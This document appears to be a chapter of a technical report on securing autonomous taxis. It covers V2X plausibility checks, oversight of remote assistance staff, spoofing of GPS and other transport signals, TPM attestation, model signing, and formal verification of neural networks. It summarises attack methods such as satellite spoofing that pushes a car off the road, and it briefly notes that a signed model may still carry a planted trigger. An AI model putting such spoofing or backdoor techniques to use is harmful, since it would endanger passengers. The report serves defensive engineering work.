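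Plausibility checks compare a message with physics and other evidence. Suppose a car reports a speed of 14 metres per second, but its reported position moves 12 metres between two messages sent a tenth of a second apart. That movement implies 120 metres per second, so at least one report is false. Other checks test whether the claimed position is within radio range, whether the car appeared suddenly, and whether it overlaps with a building or another car. A careful attacker can pass all of these by reporting an imaginary car that moves smoothly along a real lane. If the taxi's radar has a clear view of that stretch of lane and detects nothing, the taxi has much better grounds for rejecting the message.

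The strength of the radio signal is also harder to fake than the numbers in the message, because a signal weakens with distance. *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks for Misbehavior Detection in V2X Networks* (So, Petit and Starobinski, 2019) tested this on VeReMi, a public set of simulated traffic with five kinds of false position. The best check detected 83.73% of the misbehaviour, and 95.91% of its alarms were correct. If a fifth of the senders were attackers, these figures would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the honest ones.

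The VeReMi dataset has a far higher share of attackers than a normal road. With one attacker among 10,000 cars, most of the check's alarms would be false. The result is good enough to make a taxi cautious about a message, but too weak to justify automatically excluding a car from the system.

For that reason, a central body decides which vehicles to exclude. In the American design, a vehicle that notices an anomaly reports it to the misbehaviour authority, which compares reports from many vehicles and decides whether to revoke a vehicle's certificates. The authority can't just count accusations, since an attacker with 20 valid certificates could file 20 complaints against an honest car. Brecht and colleagues left the detection algorithms to later work, and list mass revocation of honest vehicles among the things a successful hacker could do.

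### Remote staff as a command channel

The assistance desk can divert the taxi with a genuine message, so its staff need as much scrutiny as any radio link. That scrutiny should cover what they may order, how they prove who they are, and what happens if one of them is dishonest.

Senator Edward Markey put such questions to seven US companies on 3 February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he also questioned industry officials at a Senate hearing the next day. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed there that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* reports that Peña said the assistants "provide guidance" and do not drive the cars. Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, said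 that the company's driving controls are in a central layer "that cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle".

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes staff who can only advise a truck that has asked for help. The table covers the other six companies' written replies.

| Company | The most remote staff can do | Identity checks described |
|---|---|---|
| **Aurora** | Give information or advice | Each session linked to a unique user |
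| **May Mobility** | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | Multi-factor login, certificates on both ends |
| **Motional** | Approve or suggest a path, direct the vehicle to stop | "Modern authentication", minimum access rights |
| **Nuro** | Give limited, structured input | "Strong authentication" |
| **Tesla** | Change the destination, lock or unlock doors, drive at up to 10 mph | Multi-factor login with a hardware device |
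| **Waymo** | Suggest a path; a US team can move a stopped car at 2 mph | Multi-factor login with a hardware device, company computers only |
| **Zoox** | Suggest a path | Multi-factor login, private network |

According to Tesla's letter of 26 March, remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less. This is hard to reconcile with Moravy's statement, though they could both be literally true if the driving software receives the remote input and passes it on to the controls itself. Either way, someone in Austin or Palo Alto can move the passenger's car. Tesla's staff can also change the destination, as happened to the diverted taxi.

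Waymo's letter of 17 February describes a narrower tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder, and says nobody had used it outside training. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* confirms that only the US-based Event Response Team could use it.

Markey particularly objects to the overseas staff. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his warning that foreign centres may be more susceptible to "physical takeover by hostile actors", who could gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. If Waymo's description is accurate, intruders in the Philippine centres would not get driver-like control, because the accounts there don't include the tool for moving cars. They could still give bad advice to any car that requested help, and the school bus case shows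 that a Waymo car can act on wrong advice.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, adds that foreign centres may fall under foreign laws and that messages take longer to reach them. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas staff and 150 for those in the US. A longer delay makes advice more likely to be out of date, but it does not affect whether the adviser is genuine. The legal point seems stronger, since an American regulator may struggle to inspect a contractor's office in another country. Senator Markey's office announced a bill covering staff location, staff qualifications, delays and reporting.

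An agent who logs in legitimately may still intend harm. Some of the companies' existing rules reduce this risk, though they may have had other purposes. Waymo's cars start each request, and an agent from a common pool answers it. With about 70 agents on duty and random assignment, a corrupt agent would have roughly a 1-in-70 chance of getting a particular taxi's next request. Tesla's staff also can't connect to cars at will. Whoever manages the assignment software could bypass this protection, so they need closer vetting than ordinary agents.

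None of the seven letters mentions two-person approval. An operator could program the taxi itself to accept certain orders only with valid signatures from two people. Both would sign the same text, including the taxi's number, the new destination, a serial number and an expiry time. The serial number and expiry time would stop an attacker from replaying a recorded order.

It makes sense to require two people for reroutes with a passenger aboard, remote door commands and direct driving. Requiring two people for everything would be too slow, since Waymo's agents normally answer within seconds. An order to pull over safely should need only one person, because a delay could be more dangerous than a mistaken stop.

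The taxi should also check the signature as close as possible to the computer that carries out the command. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, points out that CAN, a common network inside vehicles, has no built-in authentication. If the modem checks the signature and then passes the command along that network without it, an intruder on the network can bypass the modem and send the command directly.

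For the diverted taxi, a good log would show which agent sent the order, who approved it and whether the taxi had asked for help. An order sent without a request for help would be a strong warning sign. If both approvers had been bribed, the log wouldn't show it.

### Trains, ships, aircraft and drones

Other kinds of transport still rely on some unauthenticated messages. On the evening of 25 August 2023, someone stopped more than 20 trains in north-western Poland by radio. The Polish radio-stop signal is a sequence of three tones on a known frequency, and a locomotive that receives it brakes automatically. Anyone within range could send it with a cheap transmitter. More stops followed in other parts of the country, and police arrested two men in Białystok.

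The system is open because any railway worker who sees a danger must be able to stop every train nearby. Requiring signatures would have blocked the attack, but it could also block a genuine warning from a radio with an expired certificate. Accepting a stop order on weak evidence is easier to justify than accepting an order to move on equally weak evidence. The European Train Control System partly follows this logic, since trains check an authentication code on radio messages that permit them to proceed.

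Ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has no authentication. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both moored in Odesa. An autonomous ship can check AIS reports against its own radar, which might show that no ship is at the reported position. But radar can't identify a ship by name, so a real vessel using a false identity is harder to detect.

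Aircraft broadcast their position, which they usually get from satellites, in unsigned ADS-B messages. Air traffic controllers can check that position against radar or use multilateration, in which several ground stations measure when the same signal arrives. A signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the arrival times from a rooftop transmitter differ from those from an aircraft at 10,000 metres. Multilateration works only where enough stations receive the signal.

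Drones in the US must broadcast Remote ID, which gives an identifier and the positions of the drone and its control station. The rules don't require a signature, although engineers have published formats for adding one. A police officer who receives a Remote ID message can look for the drone with a camera or trace the direction of the radio signal.

| Signal | Authenticated today | Remaining cross-check |
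|---|---|---|
| **Polish radio-stop** | Nothing | Dispatcher can ask who sent it, but only after the train brakes |
| **Ship AIS** | Nothing | Radar, cameras, lookout |
| **Aircraft ADS-B** | Nothing | Radar, arrival times at several stations |
| **Drone Remote ID** | Normally nothing | Radar, cameras, radio direction finding |
| **Civil GPS** | Nothing | Inertial sensors, wheel speed, maps |
| **Galileo with authentication** | The satellite's data, but not the signal's arrival time | Inertial sensors, wheel speed, maps |

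### Checking where the vehicle is

A satellite receiver calculates its location from how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. An attacker can broadcast imitation signals with different timing, and ordinary civil GPS signals contain nothing that would let the receiver detect the imitations.

Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered free authentication since July 2025. A satellite sends its navigation data, which describe its orbit and clock, with a short code computed from a secret key, then reveals the key some seconds later. The receiver uses the key to check the code, and confirms that the key belongs to a chain that Galileo's operators signed in advance. An attacker would need the key before its release to forge the code. The receiver also needs an independent clock that is roughly right, or an attacker could replay old data with keys that are already public.

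This protects the data but not their arrival time. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a slight delay, so the receiver calculates the wrong position from authentic data. Hamad and colleagues describe the same weakness in keyless car entry, where thieves relay the signal between a car and a distant key. Such relay attacks work whatever cryptography the system uses.

The taxi therefore needs evidence of its position that doesn't come by radio. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and adding up their readings gives the distance and direction travelled, but their errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.02 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.02 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 1 metre after 10 seconds and 36 metres after a minute. Inertial sensors can easily reveal a sudden jump of 200 metres in the reported position,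 but a slow drift can go undetected if it stays within their normal error. Wheel sensors reduce that error, and matching the surroundings to a stored map can remove most of it.

Combining these sources in one calculation doesn't guarantee safety. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues used recorded sensor data to attack the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo driving system. Apollo combines satellite, inertial and laser measurements, giving more weight to whichever seem most reliable at the time. The attackers waited until the laser match was uncertain, then increased the offset in their false satellite signal, which gained so much weight that it overrode the other measurements. They succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to push the car off the road and 91.3% of attempts to move it into the oncoming lane.

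A safer design keeps at least one position estimate independent of the satellite signal and slows or stops the vehicle when the two disagree. An investigator can make the same comparison after the fact for the diverted taxi by retracing its route from wheel speeds, steering angles and camera images. If the retraced route and the satellite log end in different places, someone probably spoofed the signal or the receiver failed. If both end where the taxi stopped, its position data were probably sound.

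## Proving which software and model are running

A genuine order and an accurate position are little use if someone has replaced the software that acts on them. To find out whether this happened to the diverted taxi, the operator needs evidence of what the taxi's computers were running when it left its route. That evidence has to come from a part of the computer that the attacker's software cannot control, because an attacker who replaced the driving software can make it report the approved version number.

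### From power-on to a signed report

When a computer starts, its processor runs code from a boot ROM, memory that the chip maker fills at the factory and nobody can rewrite. In secure boot, this code checks the signature on the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, before starting it. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can check the programs that follow. If a program's signature is invalid, the computer does not start it.

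According to NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, manufacturers have to enable secure boot on the company's vehicle computers during production and cannot enable it later, either in the field or through an over-the-air update. An operator therefore has to ask about it before buying the taxis. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that on the related Jetson computers, the boot ROM uses keys stored in write-once fuses, and the checks based on those fuses end at the bootloader. The supplier should be able to explain what checks everything loaded after the bootloader, including the driving model.

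Measured boot records which programs start but doesn't block any of them. Each stage computes and stores the digest of the next program before starting it. The digests usually go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys and a set of registers. Software can change these registers only by sending the TPM a new digest *m*. The TPM then replaces the register's value *R* with H(*R* ‖ *m*), the hash of the old value joined to the new digest. The result depends on every digest so far and on their order. A malicious kernel can add more digests, but the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's own digest, and the kernel can't undo that without restarting the computer.

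Remote attestation gets this record to the operator in a form that an attacker cannot fake:

1. Before the taxi enters service, the operator obtains the digests of the approved software, usually from the manufacturer. It also registers the public half of the taxi's attestation key, which the TPM uses to sign its reports. A second key, which SUSE describes as permanently embedded in the TPM at manufacture, lets the operator confirm that the chip is genuine.
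2. The operator's server sends the taxi a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The TPM signs the nonce together with the current register values. This signed report is called a quote.
4. The taxi sends back the quote and a log of the individual measurements.
5. The server checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the register values from the log, and compares each digest in the log with the approved list.
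6. The server passes the result to the dispatch software, which assigns no passengers to a taxi that has failed.

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, would call the taxi the attester, the server the verifier, and the dispatch software the relying party. By default, the relying party doesn't trust an attester until it receives a good result from the verifier. A taxi that doesn't answer should therefore get no new passengers, even though it may only have lost its signal in a tunnel.

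The nonce prevents replay. Suppose an attacker records a good quote on Monday and replaces the taxi's software on Tuesday. When the server then sends a new nonce, the recorded quote still contains the old one. The attacker can't sign the new nonce because the key never leaves the TPM, and the TPM signs it only together with the registers' current values. A signed timestamp could also show that a quote is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many protected environments have no trustworthy clock.

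A fresh nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements it covers may be much older. If the taxi started at 6 a.m., a quote at 2 p.m. contains a kernel digest that is eight hours old. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can narrow this gap by measuring files as the system opens them. The server can then request evidence periodically and apply the operator's policy each time, as Keylime's *Attestation Security* describes for an open-source verifier.

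A vehicle can use the same procedure to check the server that sends it commands. Birkholz and colleagues describe dangerous physical equipment that accepts commands only from a device that has passed attestation. A taxi could likewise require a quote from the dispatch server before it accepts a new route while carrying a passenger. This would help against an intruder who has altered the server's software, but not one who has stolen a dispatcher's login.

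### Signing and checking the driving model

All of these checks can succeed while the taxi drives with the wrong neural network. Its weights are usually in separate files, and a policy that measures only programs won't detect a change to them.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The signing tool computes a digest for each file in the model, including weights and configuration, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Signing the files as a set matters because an attacker might leave the weights alone and edit a configuration file that specifies which camera faces forward. To verify the model, the recipient checks the signature on the manifest and then recomputes every digest. If the publisher uses a service called Sigstore, the service also records each signing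 event in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, according to the documentation for OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*. A manufacturer could monitor the log for signatures it didn't make.

An operator may also want to know where the model came from. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper on the supply chain for open models, warns that attackers may replace a model or that its developers may have trained it on poisoned data, and proposes that publishers prove properties of their datasets. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also aims for tamper-proof records about models, and Maruseac and colleagues expect future signatures to cover training data sources and the hardware used. Such records make it easier to find every taxi affected by a bad dataset. But their accuracy depends on the people who write them, and a model with a planted trigger can still have a valid signature.

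The main processor usually computes the digest of a model file, while a graphics processor (GPU) runs the network. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that even if the file is correctly signed, an attacker could change the weights after the check, as the computer copies them from one processor's memory to the other's. They propose computing the digest on the GPU itself. This also saves time, since hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. At four minutes per 100 GB, an ordinary processor would take 12 seconds to hash a 5 GB driving model, which is acceptable in a depot but too long for a stop at a traffic light. They list GPU hashing as available now and hardware attestation as dependent on future Intel hardware, so the design does not yet prove to an outsider which weights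 the GPU is using.

Another design, in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), hashes the weights once at startup and signs the digest together with the verifier's nonce. This takes little computation, but it cannot detect later changes to the weights in memory. *AttestLLM* (2025) partly addresses this problem for language models on devices. An isolated part of the processor periodically rechecks a few selected layers and resets the device if a check fails. A reset does little harm to a phone, but it could cause a crash if the device is steering a taxi at 80 km/h.

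The operator also has to update the list of approved digests whenever the manufacturer releases a new version, because retraining or compressing a model changes its digest. UN Regulation No. 156 covers the manufacturer's side of this process. During a rollout, some taxis run the old version and others the new, so the server has to accept both, but it should stop accepting the old one soon afterwards. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall the old version to bring back a flaw that the update fixed, and the taxi would still pass the check.

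### Control units that check one another

The taxi also has many small electronic control units that operate the brakes, steering and other functions. They are harder to check than the driving computer because they have little computing power. They typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too little time to verify a signature over all their firmware. *Automotive Software Attestation* (Kaster, 2024) proposes checking thin slices through the whole memory, with a different slice protecting each cell. This shortens each start-up, but an alteration may go undetected for a while.

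*A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) presents DACER, a system for detecting and repairing compromised electronic control units. Repair requires a rollback and a restart. The unit can immediately restore the last good firmware in its storage, but the malicious code keeps running in working memory until the unit restarts, and restarting a brake controller in traffic is dangerous. The vehicle's main controller is best placed to choose a safe moment, but malware on the unit may block the message that would alert it.

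DACER relies on two components in each unit that Dafoe and colleagues assume malware cannot alter: a trusted program in an isolated part of the processor, and the controller of the flash storage. They work as follows:

1. Every few seconds, the trusted program checks randomly chosen blocks of its own unit's firmware. If a check fails, the storage controller rolls the firmware back.
2. The trusted programs in a group of units share a key and a counter. From these, each one computes which unit has to answer in this round, which units will check the answer, and what the secret answer is. They don't need to exchange messages to agree on this.
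3. The selected unit's trusted program releases the answer only if all its firmware checks since the last restart have succeeded.
4. If the answer is wrong or missing, a checking unit sends an authenticated report to the main controller, which decides when to restart the suspect unit.

Malware that blocks the answer therefore exposes the unit it runs on. Malware on a checking unit can also cause a false alarm by discarding a correct answer and reporting a healthy neighbour, which would lead to an unnecessary restart.

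Dafoe and colleagues tested DACER on six Raspberry Pi computers, used in place of control units and connected by the kind of network used in cars. Computing a challenge took 14.5 milliseconds, producing the answer took 7.7, and checking it took 7.8. Rolling back the storage took 1,315.5 milliseconds, partly because the test equipment had a slow USB connection.

A calculation and a simulation give closely matching detection times. On average, the main controller detects malware in an ordinary control unit after about 41 seconds, in a zone controller (which manages a group of units) after 9 seconds, and in itself after 2 seconds. If a unit checks itself every 4 seconds and each check has a 98.2% chance of finding malware, the unit finds it after 4/0.982 − 2 ≈ 2.1 seconds on average. Subtracting 2 accounts for the malware arriving, on average, halfway between checks. With 20 units in the group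 and one challenge every 2 seconds, the infected unit then waits another 2 × 20 − 1 = 39 seconds to be challenged, which accounts for most of the 41 seconds. Challenging eight units in each round reduces the total to 6 seconds.

At 50 km/h, a taxi travels about 570 metres in 41 seconds. That does not include the wait for a safe moment or the restart itself. In a driverless taxi, the main controller would probably have to stop the vehicle before restarting its brakes or steering. Dafoe and colleagues do not specify the rules for that decision.

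The 98.2% is an assumption, and the actual chance of detection depends heavily on how much firmware the attacker changes. For example, a check of 78 random blocks has a 98.2% chance of finding malware that altered 5% of the blocks, since 1 − 0.95⁷⁸ ≈ 0.982. If the malware altered only 0.5%, the chance drops to about 32%, and the average time until the unit detects it rises from 2 seconds to about 10. DACER also covers only malware saved to storage. And because a rollback restores the previous firmware, it may restore the flaw that let the attacker in, so the taxi will need a corrected version soon.

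For the diverted taxi, a failed check on the steering unit shortly before the detour would be strong evidence of altered firmware. Investigators could learn little about the driving model from a clean DACER record, because the model may have sent the steering unit ordinary commands to turn.

### A verdict that arrives in time

Attestation of a moving vehicle has a deadline. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that approaches a junction and requests a green light. A roadside computer has to decide before the vehicle arrives. It looks up the vehicle's hardware address and firmware digest in a table of registered vehicles. It also checks whether its own software is intact, since a hacked roadside computer could give anyone a green light.

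A TPM provides evidence about the roadside computer at regular intervals, with no nonce linking it to a particular request, so the evidence can be out of date when the vehicle makes a request. Nikou and colleagues grant the request only if the evidence is valid, fresh enough, and evaluated in time. They distinguish permission from refusals due to tampering, stale evidence, or a late decision, whereas a simple yes-or-no check would treat stale evidence as good. Tampering calls for an investigation, stale evidence for more frequent measurements, and a late decision for a faster network or an earlier request.

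To calculate how early the vehicle has to send its request, let *d* be its distance from the junction and *v* its speed, so that it will arrive in *d*/*v* seconds. The system renews its evidence every *T* seconds, and *φ* is the fraction of that interval that has passed when the request arrives, from 0 just after a measurement to 1 just before the next. The evidence is then *φT* seconds old, and if the decision takes another *L* seconds, it is *φT* + *L* seconds old by the end.

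The study's policy is that the evidence may be no older at the decision than the time the vehicle had left when it made the request:

*φT* + *L* ≤ *d*/*v*

In the tests, 95% of decisions took no longer than *Q* = 0.559 seconds. Substituting *Q* for *L* and solving for the distance gives:

*d* = *v*(*Q* + *φT*)

At 110 km/h, or 30.56 metres per second, a vehicle with perfectly fresh evidence needs 30.56 × 0.559 ≈ 17 metres. With the oldest possible evidence, it needs 30.56 × 2.559 ≈ 78 metres at the configured two-second interval and 30.56 × 10.559 ≈ 323 metres at a ten-second interval, which was the longest gap the verifier would allow before treating the source as unresponsive.

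| Evidence at the request | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Just measured** | 7.8 m | 12.4 m | 17.1 m |
| **1 second old (*T* = 2 s, *φ* = 0.5)** | 21.7 m | 34.6 m | 47.6 m |
| **2 seconds old (*T* = 2 s, *φ* = 1)** | 35.5 m | 56.9 m | 78.2 m |
| **10 seconds old (*T* = 10 s, *φ* = 1)** | 146.7 m | 234.6 m | 322.6 m |

The longer distances result from the policy rather than from physics. If the operator accepted any evidence up to three seconds old, 17 metres would again be enough at 110 km/h with a two-second interval, because the oldest evidence would be 2.559 seconds old at the decision. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed limit is equally possible. Their stricter rule has the advantage that the age limit depends on the vehicle's situation, but I expect many operators would find a fixed limit easier to justify and test.

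Nikou and colleagues then tested 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age. With the two-second interval, 46 satisfied the policy. Lengthening the interval to ten seconds reduced that to 24, and making every decision five times slower instead reduced it to 27. Operators can change the interval without buying hardware, so it is the natural place to start.

The policy also prevents the system from reporting one of the four outcomes, a decision that takes too long. The evidence predates the request, so whenever a decision is late, the evidence has also passed the age limit. The system then reports stale evidence, and an operator might shorten the interval when the real problem is a slow network. A longer age limit would separate the two cases, as would collecting evidence with a nonce after each request.

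An attacker may be able to cause refusals by flooding the network, without breaking any cryptography. When Nikou and colleagues sent about 17,000 messages per second over the network, the average decision time rose from 423 to 539 milliseconds. The slowest decision took 656 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 654.5 milliseconds available when a vehicle is 20 metres away and travelling at 110 km/h. They ran only seven trials under load and did not attempt an actual attack, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

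The distances are based on 50 measurements, so the two or three slowest largely determine the 95% figure. The experiment simulated a vehicle moving at constant speed and used an ordinary computer network instead of V2X radio. A real junction also needs time to clear the crossing traffic, so a real vehicle would have to send its request earlier. An operator using the formula, for example at a depot gate that opens only for approved taxis, has to measure *Q* on its own equipment.

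The study also has two security gaps. It offers no defence against a spoofed requester, because an attacker can copy a registered vehicle's hardware address and altered firmware can report the digest listed in the table. The verifier also runs on the same roadside computer it checks. The system detected a modified file on that computer, but an attacker who controlled the whole machine could suppress or ignore the result. Nikou and colleagues suggest moving the verifier to a separate machine or having the signal controller obtain the verdict independently.

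### What a matching digest leaves open

Suppose the diverted taxi left its route at 14:07, and its quotes at 14:05 and 14:15 both match the approved list. The operator should also compare the restart counts, which a TPM 2.0 includes in its quotes. If the count went up, someone may have started other software, diverted the taxi, and restarted it with the approved version before the second quote. If the count is unchanged, the taxi probably did not load an unapproved version of any file the policy covers.

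The approved software may itself be the cause, as in the allegations against Newag, and attestation would then find nothing wrong.

An attacker might also steal a key. With the manufacturer's signing key, he can produce malicious software that secure boot accepts, though the operator can still catch it by comparing its digest with a separately kept list. With the taxi's attestation key, he can forge quotes. Birkholz and colleagues note that some manufacturers generate this key outside the device and copy it in, which gives a thief in the factory a chance to steal it. Operators should therefore prefer chips that generate their own keys.

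An attacker can also exploit a bug to change a program in memory after its measurement. The files stay the same, so their digests still match. More frequent measurements help only if they cover the changed memory, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device's state can always change immediately after it produces its evidence.

A failed attestation has no effect if the attacker controls the only computer that can act on it. The dispatch server can stop assigning passengers to a taxi that fails attestation, but it cannot make hijacked driving software pull over. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected watchdog timer that forces a device to restart unless the timer regularly receives fresh, passing attestation results. In a moving taxi, the watchdog should instead trigger a safe stop through a brake controller that does not accept commands from the driving computer.

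## Verifying a learned controller before it is used

A matching digest confirms that the taxi runs the approved neural network, but not that the approval was justified. Engineers can test the network in simulation, on the road or with deliberate attacks, but each method covers only the situations they try. With formal verification, they try to prove that the network obeys a rule in every situation of a defined kind, including those they have not tested.

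### What a proof covers

Such a proof shows that a network with fixed weights keeps its output within a given limit for every input in a given set. For example, a rule might require a braking network to brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder whenever an obstacle is 5 to 20 metres ahead and the taxi is travelling at up to 10 metres per second.

The program that looks for the proof, called a verifier, proves the rule, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the rule), or runs out of time, which is not evidence for or against the rule.

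How much a proof helps with the diverted taxi depends on the rule it proves. A proof that the network never steers off the road is no help, because the taxi stayed on the road. A more useful rule for the planning stage would be that the path stays within 50 metres of the booked route unless the planner receives a new destination or a report of a blocked road. If the operator had proved this rule and the log contained no such message, then either the planner was running different weights from those verified, it received an input outside the set the proof covers, or a later stage was at fault. A diversion caused by a forged destination or a false report of a roadblock would satisfy the rule, so the proof could not expose either.

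### A bound worked by hand

Many networks are built from ReLUs, simple units that replace a negative number with zero and leave a positive number alone. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and the output

*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − *x*)

Suppose the rule to prove is *y* ≤ 1.5. The quickest method is to calculate the range of each term separately. The first term is at most 1 because 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and the second is at most 1 because 1 − *x* lies between 0 and 1. Together, these bounds give *y* ≤ 2, which is true but doesn't prove the rule.

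The actual maximum is 1. The bound is loose because it adds the maximum of each term, but the first term reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and the second only at *x* = 0. In a large network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer.

One remedy is to split the input range and bound each part, a method called branch and bound:

| Range of *x* | First term at most | Second term at most | Bound on *y* |
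|---|---|---|---|
| **0 to 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **0 to 0.5** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.5 to 1** | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both halves satisfy *y* ≤ 1.5, so a single split proves the rule. A tighter rule needs more splits. Splitting the upper half at 0.75 lowers the worst bound to 1.25, and another split at 0.875 lowers it to 1.125.

A tighter bound can make splitting unnecessary. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(2*x* − 1) never rises above the straight line *x*, and the second term is exactly 1 − *x*. Therefore *y* ≤ *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1, which is the true maximum. This bound is tighter than the one from separate ranges because it uses the fact that both terms depend on the same *x*. Such lines rarely give the exact answer in a real network, so the best tools combine them with splitting.

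A verifier can split the inputs, as here, or split on a ReLU by treating its "zero" and "positive" cases separately. With 300 ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of them, but no known method is fast for every network.

### ACAS Xu, the first large test

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and recommends one of five actions: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The original design looked up the action in a table of more than 2 GB, which was large for certified aircraft hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 MB.

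The developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad recommendation between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a new verifier to check ten properties of an early prototype. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20.

The verifier proved that 42 of the 45 networks never recommend carrying on when the other aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. It proved one such property for all 42 networks in about eight hours and another in three and a half. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

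The most useful result was the discovery that one network violated a required property. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the network's previous advice had been "weak left", it was supposed to recommend either staying on course or continuing the weak left turn. After 11 hours, the verifier found an input for which the network recommended something else, contradicting the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

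Another property failed on 35 networks, but the developers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property didn't take into account. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly written property as well as from a bad network.

Katz and colleagues also tested how far they could disturb the inputs before the recommendation changed. At one of five points, changing each input by up to 0.05 could alter the recommendation, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. An operator could compare such a margin with the known error of the sensors.

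### What verifiers could do in 2026

The same problems are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took two or three seconds on many of them. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor.

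The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the 2026 edition had 24. The table shows the winner's results on the sets most relevant to vehicles. The parameters are mostly weights.

| Network | Parameters | Rule | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
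|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS Xu** | 13,000 | Recommendations are correct and consistent | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| **Large image classifier (VGG-16)** | 138 million | Label survives small changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| **Indoor object classifiers** | 0.5–7.4 million | Label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| **Simplified object detector (YOLO)** | Not comparable | Detector still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
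| **Small vision transformers** | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| **Traffic sign classifiers** | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives pixel changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for transformers two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Verification is also harder when the rule allows larger changes to the input, because a larger set of inputs leaves more ReLUs undecided.

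The traffic sign result should worry a taxi operator most. The three classifiers recognised between 82% and 96% of German test signs, yet no tool proved any rule about them. The classifiers were compact networks for cheap hardware, and the proofs were attempted on only nine images with five sizes of disturbance each, so the result doesn't apply directly to a commercial taxi. But it does show that a high test score implies little about how a classifier handles deliberately altered images.

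Verifiers can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The designers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "safe" every time might not have been caught. ACT also gave ten bad answers elsewhere, so the winner's figure of 123 is safer to rely on.

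Rounding causes subtler trouble, because many proofs treat numbers as exact while a computer rounds them at every step. On a set of 50 cruise-control problems, the competition's winner claimed 34 proofs and two other tools earned credit for 17 counterexamples. The total is 51, so at least one rule was counted as both proved and broken. This probably happened because the competition also credits counterexamples that miss the limit by up to 0.0001, but does not use them to reject a proof.

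An operator who relies on a proof should therefore ask for a second, independently written verifier to confirm it, and for a safety margin much larger than the rounding error. Independent verifiers may become easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, in two months by having an AI model write the code, and the organisers penalised none of its answers. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

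### From one decision to a whole manoeuvre

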